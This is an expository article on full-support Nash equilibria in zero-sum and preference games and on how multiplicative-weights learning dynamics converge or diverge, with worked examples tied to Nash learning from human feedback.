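# Full-support Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and the convergence of learning dynamics

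## What is a full-support equilibrium?

A full-support equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player plays every available action with positive probability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each at equilibrium. Such equilibria are also called interior, fully mixed or totally mixed. Full support matters little to a player who already knows the equilibrium and only wants to play it. But when players start out ignorant of the equilibrium and adjust their probabilities a little after every round, full support has a large effect on whether they reach it and how quickly.

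### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff matrix A describes the game. Each row of A is an action for the first player, and each column is an action for the second. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. If they choose row i and column j, the first player receives A_ij and the second receives −A_ij.

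Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, start with a betting game in which each player has two actions. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and Chooser names a hand and keeps what she finds there. A Hider who always uses his right hand soon loses two coins a round, and a Chooser who always names the right hand soon finds it empty, so both should randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions that get positive probability. If Hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3, Chooser wins 2/3 of a coin on average whichever hand she names. She also averages 2/3 of a coin, whatever Hider does, if she names the left hand with probability 2/3.

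The two numbers agree, and the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, says that they always will. Write x for the first player's mixed strategy and y for the second's, so that the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Then for every finite matrix A,

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least the second player can hold her to. The two sides are equal, and their common value is called the value of the game. In the coin game it is 2/3. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*) in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which each player's strategy secures the value.

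Away from equilibrium, at least one player has a profitable deviation. The duality gap is the total amount the two players could gain by their best deviations:

gap(x, y) = max_x′ x′ᵀAy − min_y′ xᵀAy′.

Suppose Hider and Chooser each pick left or right with equal probability. Chooser then wins 3/4 of a coin on average. She could raise that to 1 by always naming the right hand, and Hider could cut it to 1/2 by always using his left. The gap is the sum of these two possible improvements, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

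Both strategies in the coin game's equilibrium have full support, and each leaves the opponent indifferent between the two hands. Karlin and Peres point out that this indifference is necessary. If one action in a player's mix earned more than another, she could gain by moving probability from the worse to the better, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. In a full-support equilibrium, all of a player's actions must therefore earn her the same payoff.

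### Preference games

Now take a finite list of responses to some question, and a population of people who compare the responses two at a time. The preference matrix P has, as its entry for responses a and b, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b, minus one half. A positive entry means that a wins the comparison more often than not. The preference game is the zero-sum game with P as its payoff matrix: each player picks a response and wants people to prefer it to the other player's. (Without the subtraction the two payoffs would sum to one instead of zero, which changes nothing about who should play what.)

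Alignment researchers use this game because *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model towards the game's equilibrium. This equilibrium is a policy (a probability distribution over responses) that no other policy beats more than half the time. The more common method learns a single score for each response and maximises it, but scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

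The matrix P is skew-symmetric, which means that P_ab = −P_ba. For example, if people prefer a to b with probability 0.6, they prefer b to a with probability 0.4, so P_ab = 0.1 and P_ba = −0.1. Any strategy π therefore breaks even against itself, because each pair a, b contributes π_a π_b (P_ab + P_ba) = 0 to the sum πᵀPπ.

The value of the game is therefore zero. If it were positive, the first player would have a strategy that wins on average against every strategy, including itself, but no strategy can win on average against itself. The value can't be negative for the same reason, since the second player would then have such a strategy.

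A strategy that is optimal for one player is also optimal for the other. Suppose π guarantees the first player at least zero, so that πᵀPσ ≥ 0 for every opposing strategy σ. If the second player uses π instead, the first player's payoff from any strategy σ is σᵀPπ, which by skew-symmetry equals −πᵀPσ ≤ 0. So π also keeps the first player's payoff to at most zero, and the pair (π, π) is an equilibrium. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, states the general theorem that when the payoff matrix is skew-symmetric, the value is zero and the two players have the same set of optimal strategies. For this reason, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call the single strategy π, rather than the pair, a Nash equilibrium of P.

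Checking whether π is an equilibrium now takes one matrix multiplication. The vector Pπ lists the payoff of each response against π, and π is an equilibrium when no entry of Pπ is above zero. The duality gap is twice the largest entry of Pπ, because when both players play π, each earns zero and could gain at most that entry by deviating.

### A three-response example

Suppose there are three responses. People prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.6, response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.7, and response 3 to response 1 with probability 0.8. Each response beats one of the others and loses to the third. Subtracting one half from each probability gives the preference matrix:

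| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Response 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Response 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

No single response is an equilibrium, since each has a response that beats it. To find a full-support one, set every payoff to zero. The first row gives 0.1π₂ = 0.3π₃, so response 2 needs three times the probability of response 3. The second row gives 0.1π₁ = 0.2π₃, so response 1 needs twice the probability of response 3. The probabilities must sum to one, which leaves π* = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Checking all three rows:

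- Response 1 earns 0.1 × 1/2 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.
- Response 2 earns −0.1 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/6 = −1/30 + 1/30 = 0.
- Response 3 earns 0.3 × 1/3 − 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

No response earns more than zero against π*, so π* is an equilibrium. It has full support because all three of its probabilities are positive.

In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Response 3 gets the smallest weight, 1/6, because the contest between responses 1 and 2 is the closest. A ranking by popularity would give a different result, since responses 2 and 3 both win 55% of the time, averaged over their two opponents, and response 1 wins only 40%. The same rule reproduces an equilibrium that Munos and colleagues compute for a cycle among three responses, where three equally common types of people produce equal margins and each response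 gets a weight of one third.

The probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give round fractions, but they are slightly too high to come from a population of consistent people. Anyone with a fixed ranking of the three responses agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the probabilities for such a population could sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1, so some people in the example must be choosing inconsistently, though this doesn't affect the mathematics.

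If we add a fourth response that loses to each of the other three with probability 0.9, its row in the matrix has −0.4 against each of them, and its column has 0.4. The old equilibrium, extended to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6, 0), is still an equilibrium because the first three responses still earn zero against it and the fourth earns −0.4. But the fourth response has zero probability, so this equilibrium does not have full support in the larger game.

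Every equilibrium gives the fourth response zero probability. Suppose some strategy σ played it with probability s > 0. The old equilibrium would earn 0.4s on average against σ, all of it from the times when σ plays the fourth response. An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any strategy, so σ is not an equilibrium. The size of the margin hardly matters. If the fourth response lost with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, the payoff would be 0.01s, which is still positive, so there would still be no full-support equilibrium.

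### Distance from equilibrium

To say that a learning rule approaches an equilibrium or drifts away from it, one needs a measure of distance. The duality gap measures how much an opponent could exploit the current strategy. The other standard choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves:

KL(π*‖π) = Σ_a π*_a log(π*_a / π_a),

with the natural logarithm, and with any term where π*_a = 0 counting as zero. It is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two arguments changes the answer.

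In the three-response game, take π to be the uniform strategy u = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a natural place for a learner to start. The ratios π*_a / u_a are 1, 3/2 and 1/2, so

KL(π*‖u) = 1/3 × log 1 + 1/2 × log 1.5 + 1/6 × log 0.5 ≈ 0 + 0.203 − 0.116 ≈ 0.087.

With the arguments swapped, the divergence is about 0.096. Responses 2 and 3 each earn 1/30 against the uniform strategy, so the duality gap is 1/15, or about 0.067.

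At (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), near the edge of the strategy space, the KL divergence from π* is about 2.07, and it grows without limit as the two small probabilities approach zero. The duality gap at the same point is 0.584, and it never exceeds 0.6 in this game. The KL divergence is unbounded because π* has full support. Every action has positive weight in π*, so the logarithmic term for an action grows without limit as a strategy's probability of playing it approaches zero. In the four-response game, abandoning the bad response adds nothing to the divergence, because the equilibrium gives that response no weight.

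A small KL divergence guarantees a small duality gap. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, give the inequality for games with a full-support equilibrium: the gap is at most twice the largest absolute payoff times the square root of the KL divergence summed over both players. When both players use the uniform strategy, this gives a valid but loose bound of 0.6 × √0.174 ≈ 0.25. They also warn that a small gap does not guarantee a small KL divergence, so results about convergence in KL are generally stronger.

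### Last iterate and average iterate

A learning rule produces one strategy per step, and each strategy is called an iterate. The last iterate is the strategy at the final step, and the average iterate is the mean of the strategies over all steps. The average iterate can converge to equilibrium even when the last iterate does not.

For an extreme example in the three-response game, suppose a learner puts all its probability on one response at each step. Over a long run, it plays response 1 in a third of the steps, response 2 in half and response 3 in a sixth. Its average iterate is exactly π*, but at every step some other response beats its current strategy, with probability 0.8, 0.6 or 0.7 depending on which response it is playing.

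Convergence of the average strategies is the older and easier guarantee. Freund and Schapire established it in 1999. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), it holds in zero-sum games for all no-regret algorithms, which in the long run do about as well on average as the best fixed action in hindsight. This is enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium of a small matrix game, because they can run the algorithm and average the strategies it produces.

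The average iterate is harder to use for someone who wants to deploy a trained policy, because the policy is a neural network, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general produce a network whose response probabilities are the average of theirs. To play the average iterate exactly, a developer would have to keep a copy of the network from every step and pick one at random for each answer. Munos and colleagues cite this need to store past policies as a drawback of the older regret-based algorithms, given how much memory large language models take up. The network a developer has at the end of training is the last iterate, so the last iterate itself needs to be good. Chen and colleagues make last-iterate convergence their first requirement for a usable method.

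It is puzzling that a full-support equilibrium makes the last iterate of one learning rule diverge and that of another converge fast, when the two rules differ by a single term. Multiplicative weights, the classic no-regret rule, scales each action's probability up or down according to how well the action is currently doing. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in games with a full-support equilibrium this rule moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Optimistic multiplicative weights adds one correction, for how the payoffs have just changed. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever a preference game has a full-support equilibrium, the last iterate of the optimistic rule converges to such an equilibrium, and that after an initial stretch its distance from the equilibrium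 shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

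## What does full support imply about the other equilibria of the game?

If a zero-sum game has a full-support equilibrium, every action earns the same payoff against every equilibrium, including those that leave some actions out. In a preference game, this replaces the inequalities that define an equilibrium with linear equations. It also leads to an exact test for whether a full-support equilibrium exists.

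### Every action ties

Take a zero-sum game with payoff matrix A and value v, and suppose the first player has an equilibrium strategy x* that uses every row. Let y be any equilibrium strategy for the second player. Since y holds the first player to the value, no row earns more than v against it, so v − (Ay)_i ≥ 0 for every row i. But x* guarantees at least v, so it must earn exactly v against y:

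Σ_i x*_i (v − (Ay)_i) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Every x*_i is positive, so (Ay)_i = v for every row. The same argument works for the columns when the second player has an equilibrium strategy that uses all of them.

This is stronger than the indifference in the coin game, where a player's actions all earned the same payoff against the opponent's strategy in the same equilibrium. Here y can come from a different equilibrium and may give some actions zero probability.

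In a preference game, the value is zero and both players have the same equilibrium strategies. The result then becomes the one Chen and colleagues prove, that if a full-support equilibrium exists, a strategy π is an equilibrium if and only if Pπ = 0. The "if" direction holds even without a full-support equilibrium, because π is an equilibrium whenever no entry of Pπ is positive. The "only if" direction follows from the argument above with v = 0.

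If the game has a full-support equilibrium, its equilibria are the probability vectors π with Pπ = 0. Without one, this can fail. In the earlier four-response game, for example, the fourth response earns less than zero against the equilibrium, so Pπ is not zero.

Because P is skew-symmetric, Pπ* = 0 also implies that the equilibrium π* has expected payoff π*ᵀPσ = −σᵀPπ* = 0 against any strategy σ, however bad. In the three-response game, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) gains nothing even against someone who always gives response 1, the weakest of the three on average.

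### A test for full support

The same argument can rule out full support. If an action earns strictly less than the equilibrium strategy in some equilibrium, no equilibrium can use that action, which is why none uses the bad fourth response.

The converse, which Raghavan calls the equalizer theorem, is harder. If a column yields exactly the value against every optimal strategy of the first player, then the second player has an optimal strategy that gives that column positive probability. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, had already proved the equivalent statement that the actions that appear in some optimal strategy are exactly those that yield the value against all of the opponent's optimal strategies.

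For a preference game the proof is short. Suppose no equilibrium uses response a. Then no vector u with non-negative entries satisfies both Pu ≤ 0 and u_a = 1, because dividing such a u by its sum would give an equilibrium that uses a. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities with no solution, now guarantees a vector f with these properties:

- f has no negative entries;
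- fᵀP has no negative entries;
- the entry of fᵀP for response a is strictly positive.

Dividing *f* by its sum gives a strategy that no response beats on average. This strategy is therefore an equilibrium, and it strictly beats *a*.

Each response therefore falls into exactly one of two groups: either some equilibrium uses it, or some equilibrium strictly beats it.

Full support also requires a single equilibrium that uses every response. If no entry of Pπ or Pσ is above zero, then no entry of P times their average is above zero either, so any average of equilibria is an equilibrium. If we choose, for each response, an equilibrium that uses it, then the equal-weight average of these equilibria uses every response. Chen and colleagues assume that each response has positive probability in some equilibrium, which looks weaker, and note that the two forms are equivalent.

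Together, these results show that a preference game has a full-support equilibrium if and only if no equilibrium strictly beats any response. In a general zero-sum game, the condition must hold for both players, so each player's actions must all earn exactly that player's value against every optimal strategy of the opponent.

The criterion requires every equilibrium to tie with every response, so finding one that does is not enough. Suppose people split evenly between responses 1 and 2, and between responses 1 and 3, but prefer response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.6. Always giving response 1 is an equilibrium that ties with every response, so Pπ = 0 has a solution in the simplex. But always giving response 2 is also an equilibrium, and it beats response 3, so no equilibrium uses response 3.

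A full-support equilibrium requires a solution of Pπ = 0 with every entry positive. A single linear program can test for this by maximising the smallest entry of π subject to Pπ = 0 and the entries summing to one. If the maximum is positive, a full-support equilibrium exists.

The equalizer theorem also requires finitely many actions. Shapley and colleagues give a game with infinitely many rows and columns where it fails. One column always has payoff zero. Each other column j has a positive payoff c_j in every row except row j, where the payoff is c_j − 1, and the c_j sum to one. The first player's only optimal strategy plays row j with probability c_j, which makes the expected payoff zero in every column. But the second player's only optimal strategy is to play the column whose payoff is always zero. Any other optimal strategy would have to play each of infinitely many columns with at least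 some fixed positive probability, and those probabilities could not sum to one.

### Existence, uniqueness and completely mixed games

Having a full-support equilibrium is easy to confuse with having only one equilibrium. Neither implies the other.

To get full support without uniqueness, add to the three-response game a copy of response 3, perhaps the same answer in slightly different words. The copy has the same record as the original against responses 1 and 2, and people split evenly between the copy and the original. The equations Pπ = 0 now fix only the total probability of the two copies, which must be 1/6. The equilibria are

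(1/3, 1/2, s, 1/6 − s) for any s from 0 to 1/6.

The game has infinitely many equilibria, and all but the two at the ends of the range of s have full support. The one at s = 1/6 was also an equilibrium when the fourth response was a bad one. The bad response lost to that equilibrium strategy, but the copy that replaced it ties, so other equilibria can include the copy.

With n responses, the equilibrium set has n − rank(P) − 1 dimensions. The null space of P has n − rank(P) dimensions, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one removes one of them. Requiring the probabilities to be non-negative doesn't reduce the dimension further, because they are all positive at a full-support equilibrium and stay positive under small changes. The cloned game has four responses and rank 2, so its equilibria form the one-dimensional line segment above. The original game has three responses and rank 2,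 so it has a single equilibrium.

An equilibrium can be unique without having full support. This happens when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Always giving that response is an equilibrium, and it is the only one because any strategy that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average.

Irving Kaplansky studied a stricter condition in 1945. A game is completely mixed when every optimal strategy of both players uses every action. Raghavan proves that every completely mixed game has a square payoff matrix and a unique optimal strategy for each player.

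Uniqueness follows from the tie argument. Suppose the second player had two optimal strategies. Every row earns v against both, so every row earns v against every point on the line through them. If we follow that line until some probability reaches zero, we reach an optimal strategy that leaves out an action, but a completely mixed game has no such strategy.

To show that A is square, we can add a constant to all the payoffs, if necessary, so that v is not zero, since this changes no optimal strategy. Now suppose Az = 0 for some non-zero vector z. The first player's optimal strategy x* earns v in every column, so 0 = x*ᵀAz = v Σ_j z_j, and the entries of z sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of z to the second player's optimal strategy would then produce another optimal strategy, contradicting uniqueness. So the columns of A are linearly independent. The same argument shows that the rows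 are too, so A is square.

A completely mixed game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and that equilibrium has full support. Conversely, a game whose only equilibrium has full support is completely mixed. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a coin if the choices match and loses one if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If the second player gets an extra way to show tails, the matrix becomes two by three. Full-support equilibria still exist, but the equilibrium is no longer unique because the second player can divide the probability of tails between the two ways in any proportion.

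| Game | Has a full-support equilibrium | Has only one equilibrium | Completely mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-response cycle | yes | yes | yes |
| Cycle with response 3 cloned | yes | no | no |
| Cycle with a bad fourth response | no | yes | no |
| Any game with a Condorcet winner and at least one other response | no | yes | no |
| 1 ties with 2 and 3, and 2 beats 3 | no | no | no |
| Matching pennies | yes | yes | yes |
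| Matching pennies with an extra tails | yes | no | no |

Matching pennies has two actions per player, and a preference game with two responses cannot be completely mixed. Brandl (2016) notes in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that Kaplansky observed the same for every even number of responses.

It is less clear how much multiple equilibria matter in practice. Chen and colleagues motivate their theorem, which does not assume uniqueness, by saying that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. But Brandl proves that if a skew-symmetric matrix is drawn at random from a distribution with a density, its equilibrium is unique with probability one. Multiple equilibria require exact coincidences among the payoffs, such as clones or ties. Chen and colleagues build such coincidences into most of their test games by first choosing random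 policies and then constructing P so that it sends all of them to zero.

These coincidences are also fragile. Suppose people prefer the original response 3 to its copy with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. The strategy (1/3, 1/2, 1/6, 0) is still an equilibrium, but the copy now earns about −0.0017 against it, so by the criterion no equilibrium uses the copy. Changing one comparison by one percentage point therefore removes every full-support equilibrium and leaves a single equilibrium without full support. Not requiring uniqueness is a gain for games with exact duplicates, but it doesn't help with near-duplicates like this one.

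Chen and colleagues show that if a full-support equilibrium exists, then for any full-support starting strategy π, exactly one equilibrium π* minimises KL(π*‖π), even when there are infinitely many equilibria, and π* has full support. An equilibrium that leaves out an action cannot be the closest to π, because the slope of x log x is minus infinity at zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability onto the missing action always reduces the divergence. In the cloned game, the equilibrium closest to the uniform strategy is (1/3, 1/2, 1/12, 1/12). If the learner instead starts with three times as much probability on the original as on the copy, the closest equilibrium keeps that ratio, at (1/3, 1/2, 1/8, 1/24). Optimistic multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium closest to its starting strategy.

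### Harmonic games

Zero-sum games with a full-support equilibrium belong to a wider class called harmonic games, which can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) use this class to extend results about optimistic learning beyond two-player zero-sum games.

A game is harmonic if we can assign a fixed positive weight to each action of each player so that the weighted gains from switching actions add up to zero at every combination of actions. A weighted gain is the change in a player's payoff when she switches to another action while the others stay put, multiplied by the weight of the action she switches to. The sum covers all players and all the switches available to them.

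In a zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium (x*, y*), the equilibrium probabilities serve as the weights. Suppose the players choose row i and column j, so the first player receives A_ij. Against every column, x* gives the first player an expected payoff of v, so the first player's weighted gains from switching add up to v − A_ij. Every row gives the first player an expected payoff of v against y*, so the second player's weighted gains add up to A_ij − v, and the two sums cancel. If (x*, y*) left out an action, that action's weight would be zero, which the definition does not allow.

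Conversely, every harmonic game has a full-support equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use an equivalent description of harmonic games, due to Legacci and colleagues, in which each player has a central strategy that uses all of her actions, and they show that these strategies form an equilibrium. So a two-player zero-sum game is harmonic exactly when it has a full-support equilibrium.

The averaging argument does not carry over to the wider class. Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct a harmonic game with three players and two actions each. In one equilibrium, player 3 chooses her first action with probability 3/4 and the other two mix evenly between their actions. In another, player 1 chooses her first action with probability 3/4 and players 2 and 3 mix evenly. At the midpoint, players 1 and 3 each choose their first action with probability 5/8 and player 2 still mixes evenly. This is not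 an equilibrium, because player 2 can gain by deviating.

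## Why does plain multiplicative weights move away from a full-support equilibrium?

If multiplicative weights took infinitely small steps, it would circle a full-support equilibrium forever at a constant KL divergence. Its actual steps have a finite length, so each one follows the tangent to that path and ends slightly further from the equilibrium than it began.

### The rule and self-play

Multiplicative weights (MWU) multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its current payoff times a step size η, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a learner in a preference game plays against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Response a then earns (Pπ)_a, and the next strategy π′ is

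π′_a = π_a exp(η(Pπ)_a) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π_b exp(η(Pπ)_b).

In a symmetric game, two separate players who both use MWU from the same starting strategy do this, because they face the same payoffs and make the same updates.

The rule is simpler in terms of log-weights. Give each response a a number θ_a and set π_a = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b). This is the softmax formula, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The update becomes

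θ′ = θ + ηPπ,

so each log-weight is a running total of the response's payoffs, scaled by η. Only the differences between log-weights matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Infinitely small steps

Now let η shrink towards zero, and measure time as η times the number of steps. The log-weights then change at the rate Pπ, and the probabilities follow

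dπ_a/dt = π_a (Pπ)_a.

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, where the share of a genotype in a population grows according to how much fitter it is than the average. In general the equation subtracts the average payoff from (Pπ)_a, but in self-play that average is zero.

To find out whether π approaches an equilibrium π*, differentiate the KL divergence. Only the terms −π*_a log π_a change over time, so

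d/dt KL(π*‖π) = −Σ_a π*_a (Pπ)_a = Σ_a π_a (Pπ*)_a,

where the second equality uses the skew-symmetry of P. The right-hand side is the average payoff of the current strategy against the equilibrium. No response earns more than zero against an equilibrium, so the divergence can never rise. If π* has full support, every response earns exactly zero against it, and the divergence never falls either. Full support turns the inequality into a conservation law.

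In the three-response game with equilibrium (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), play therefore stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium. If play starts from the uniform strategy, the KL divergence stays at 0.087 and the probability of response 3 oscillates between about 0.05 and 0.35 without settling at 1/6. Close to the equilibrium, one cycle takes about 63 units of time.

If the fourth response is instead a bad one that loses to each of the others with probability 0.9, the derivative is −0.4π₄, so the divergence falls as long as the fourth response has any probability. Starting from the uniform strategy, the divergence falls from 0.375 towards 0.087, its value in the three-response game. The first three responses gain equally from beating the fourth, so their relative proportions trace the same closed curve as before. Continuous-time play therefore eliminates the bad response and then cycles among the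 other three.

With more than three responses, the strategies at a given divergence form a surface instead of a curve, and conservation alone doesn't guarantee that play returns to where it started. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in a two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except from a negligible set of starting points.

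The proof follows a small set of starting points in the space of log-weight differences. The set changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, because the rate at which each log-weight changes depends only on the opponent's strategy, not on its own value. The set also stays in a bounded region, because the two players' KL divergences from the equilibrium have a constant sum and the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, so no action's probability can get too close to zero. A set that keeps its volume in a bounded region eventually has to overlap places it has already been. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) makes the analogy with physics explicit by treating the total distance from equilibrium as the conserved energy of a mechanical system.

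The words "almost every" leave a gap for preference games, because in self-play both players start with the same strategy. Such starting points have zero volume in the space of all strategy pairs, so the theorem could fail on every one of them. Boone and Piliouras (2019) closed this gap in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* by proving that in symmetric zero-sum games with a single shared strategy, the replicator equation is recurrent if and only if a full-support equilibrium exists. If none exists, every trajectory that starts with all probabilities positive converges to the boundary, and the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero.

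### Steps of finite size

A computer has to take steps of some finite size. Substituting the MWU update into the definition of KL divergence gives the exact change in one step:

KL(π*‖π′) − KL(π*‖π) = log Z − η π*ᵀPπ.

When there is a full-support equilibrium, the last term is zero and only log Z remains. Z is the average of exp(η × payoff) over the responses, weighted by the current strategy. Since the average payoff is zero and the exponential function is strictly convex, Z is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the payoffs are equal, in which case they are all zero and π is already an equilibrium. From any other strategy with all probabilities positive, the divergence rises at every step, whatever the step size.

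For small η, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

log Z ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of the payoffs under π).

The equilibrium π* does not appear in this formula. A step of MWU therefore increases the KL divergence from every equilibrium by the same amount if the game has many, as it does when one response has an exact copy.

In the first step of the three-response game from the uniform strategy, with η = 1, the payoffs are −1/15, 1/30 and 1/30. Their variance is 1/450, so the approximation gives a rise in divergence of 1/900, or about 0.0011. The exact value, log((e^(−1/15) + 2e^(1/30))/3), is also about 0.0011. The new strategy is roughly (0.311, 0.344, 0.344). Response 2 has moved towards its equilibrium probability of 1/2, but responses 1 and 3 have moved away from theirs, and overall the divergence has risen from 0.0872 to 0.0883.

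A smaller step size slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Dividing η by ten makes the drift per step a hundred times smaller, but a lap takes ten times as many steps, so the drift per lap is only about ten times smaller. Near the equilibrium in this game, the divergence grows by a factor of about 1.9 per lap when η = 1 and about 1.06 when η = 0.1.

Without a full-support equilibrium, the term −η π*ᵀPπ can pull play inwards. For small η this pull is much stronger than the outward drift, because the pull is proportional to η and the drift to η². In the four-response game, the first step from the uniform strategy with η = 1 has an inward pull of 0.1 and an outward drift of about 0.014, so the divergence falls. But the pull is also proportional to the probability of the fourth response, so it vanishes as that response disappears, and play then drifts outwards among the remaining three.

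### Convergence to the boundary

Bailey and Piliouras proved two results about MWU in two-player zero-sum games. If the game has a full-support equilibrium, the KL divergence from it never decreases, which pushes play towards the boundary of the strategy space. If it has none, play converges to the part of the boundary where each player uses only actions that appear in some equilibrium. Within that part, the first result applies again, and play moves away from the equilibria unless it starts at one.

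The region can be a single point. When a preference game has a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others, always giving that response is the only equilibrium, so plain MWU converges to it. Plain MWU fails when the equilibrium needs a mixture of responses.

Cheung independently spelled out what convergence to the boundary means when there is a full-support equilibrium, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. For any positive threshold, there is a time after which, at every step, some player has an action with probability below the threshold.

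The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the divergence stayed below some limit forever. Play would then stay at least some fixed distance from the boundary, because the divergence goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero. It would also stay at least some fixed distance from every equilibrium, because the divergence from each of them only rises. In the region that remains, the variance of the payoffs has a positive minimum, so every step adds at least a fixed amount to the divergence, which must eventually exceed the limit.

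The players' strategies do not settle at the boundary after reaching it. Cheung also showed that if the full-support equilibrium is unique and the step sizes are small enough, at least two of the action probabilities fall below any given threshold infinitely often and climb back above a fixed positive level infinitely often. If an action disappeared for good, the players would in effect be playing a smaller game with a different value, but their long-run average payoffs have to stay close to the value of the full game.

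Bailey and Piliouras extended the result to players with different or decreasing step sizes, to networks of zero-sum games, and to the wider family of follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) rules. An FTRL rule picks the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty. A negative entropy penalty gives MWU, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient descent. According to Cheung, FTRL rules that always keep every probability positive, as MWU does, converge to the boundary, while for other FTRL rules the theorem guarantees only that play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

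### The speed of the drift

These results left open how fast play leaves. In their work on harmonic games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that the departure is geometric. For a two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, their theorem implies that with a small enough step size the divergence after t steps is at least

(starting divergence) × (1 + βη²)^t

for as long as it stays below any ceiling chosen in advance. The constant β is positive and depends on the game, the starting point, the equilibrium and the ceiling.

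In the three-response game, such a rate arises because both the divergence and the variance of the payoffs are proportional to the square of the displacement near the equilibrium. Each step therefore multiplies the divergence by a nearly constant factor of about 1 + 0.01η².

The ceiling is necessary because the divergence can't grow geometrically forever. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, log Z is at most η²r²/8 when the payoffs span a range of r. In the three-response game r never exceeds 0.5, so with η = 1 the divergence grows at most linearly, by no more than 1/32 per step, even far from equilibrium.

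### Learning from sampled actions

So far each player has updated on the opponent's exact probabilities, but in practice a learner may see only an action drawn from them. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) studied this version in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*. At every step, each player draws an action, then updates on the payoff that each of its own actions would have earned against the action the opponent drew.

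Sampling makes the instability worse. The exact rule stays at equilibrium if it starts there, but the stochastic rule moves away. In the three-response game with η = 1, a player who starts at the equilibrium (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and faces one response drawn from the same distribution has an expected divergence of about 0.01 after one update. This is roughly nine times the increase in divergence when the exact rule takes its first step from the uniform strategy.

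For games with a full-support equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers, Bailey and colleagues proved that the fraction of time spent in any region bounded away from the boundary tends to zero. They proved a stronger result for two players using stochastic MWU, who in the limit spend almost all their time playing effectively pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, each player would almost always be nearly certain to make one particular choice, and an opponent who knew that choice could beat it every time. The theorem for the exact rule is weaker because a strategy on the boundary can still mix several actions.

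### Why the average iterate still converges

The classical guarantee that the average iterate approaches equilibrium still holds. In continuous time, this is because every log-probability returns to its starting value after one complete lap of a closed curve, so each response's payoffs over the lap must add up to zero. Every response therefore earns zero against the average strategy over the lap, which makes that average an equilibrium.

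With finite steps, a similar calculation gives a bound. Start from the uniform strategy over n responses and run MWU in self-play for T steps. The log-probability of response a changes by η times its total payoff, minus the sum of log Z over all steps. It cannot rise by more than log n, because no probability exceeds one. Dividing by ηT gives a limit on what response a can earn against the average strategy π̄:

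(Pπ̄)_a ≤ log n / (ηT) + (average of log Z) / η.

The outward drift, log Z, appears here as an error term. Payoffs in a preference game span a range of at most 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma this term is below η/8. If the number of steps T is known in advance, setting η = √(8 log n / T) gives the average strategy a duality gap of at most √(2 log n / T). For n = 3 responses and T = 10,000 steps, this bound is about 0.015.

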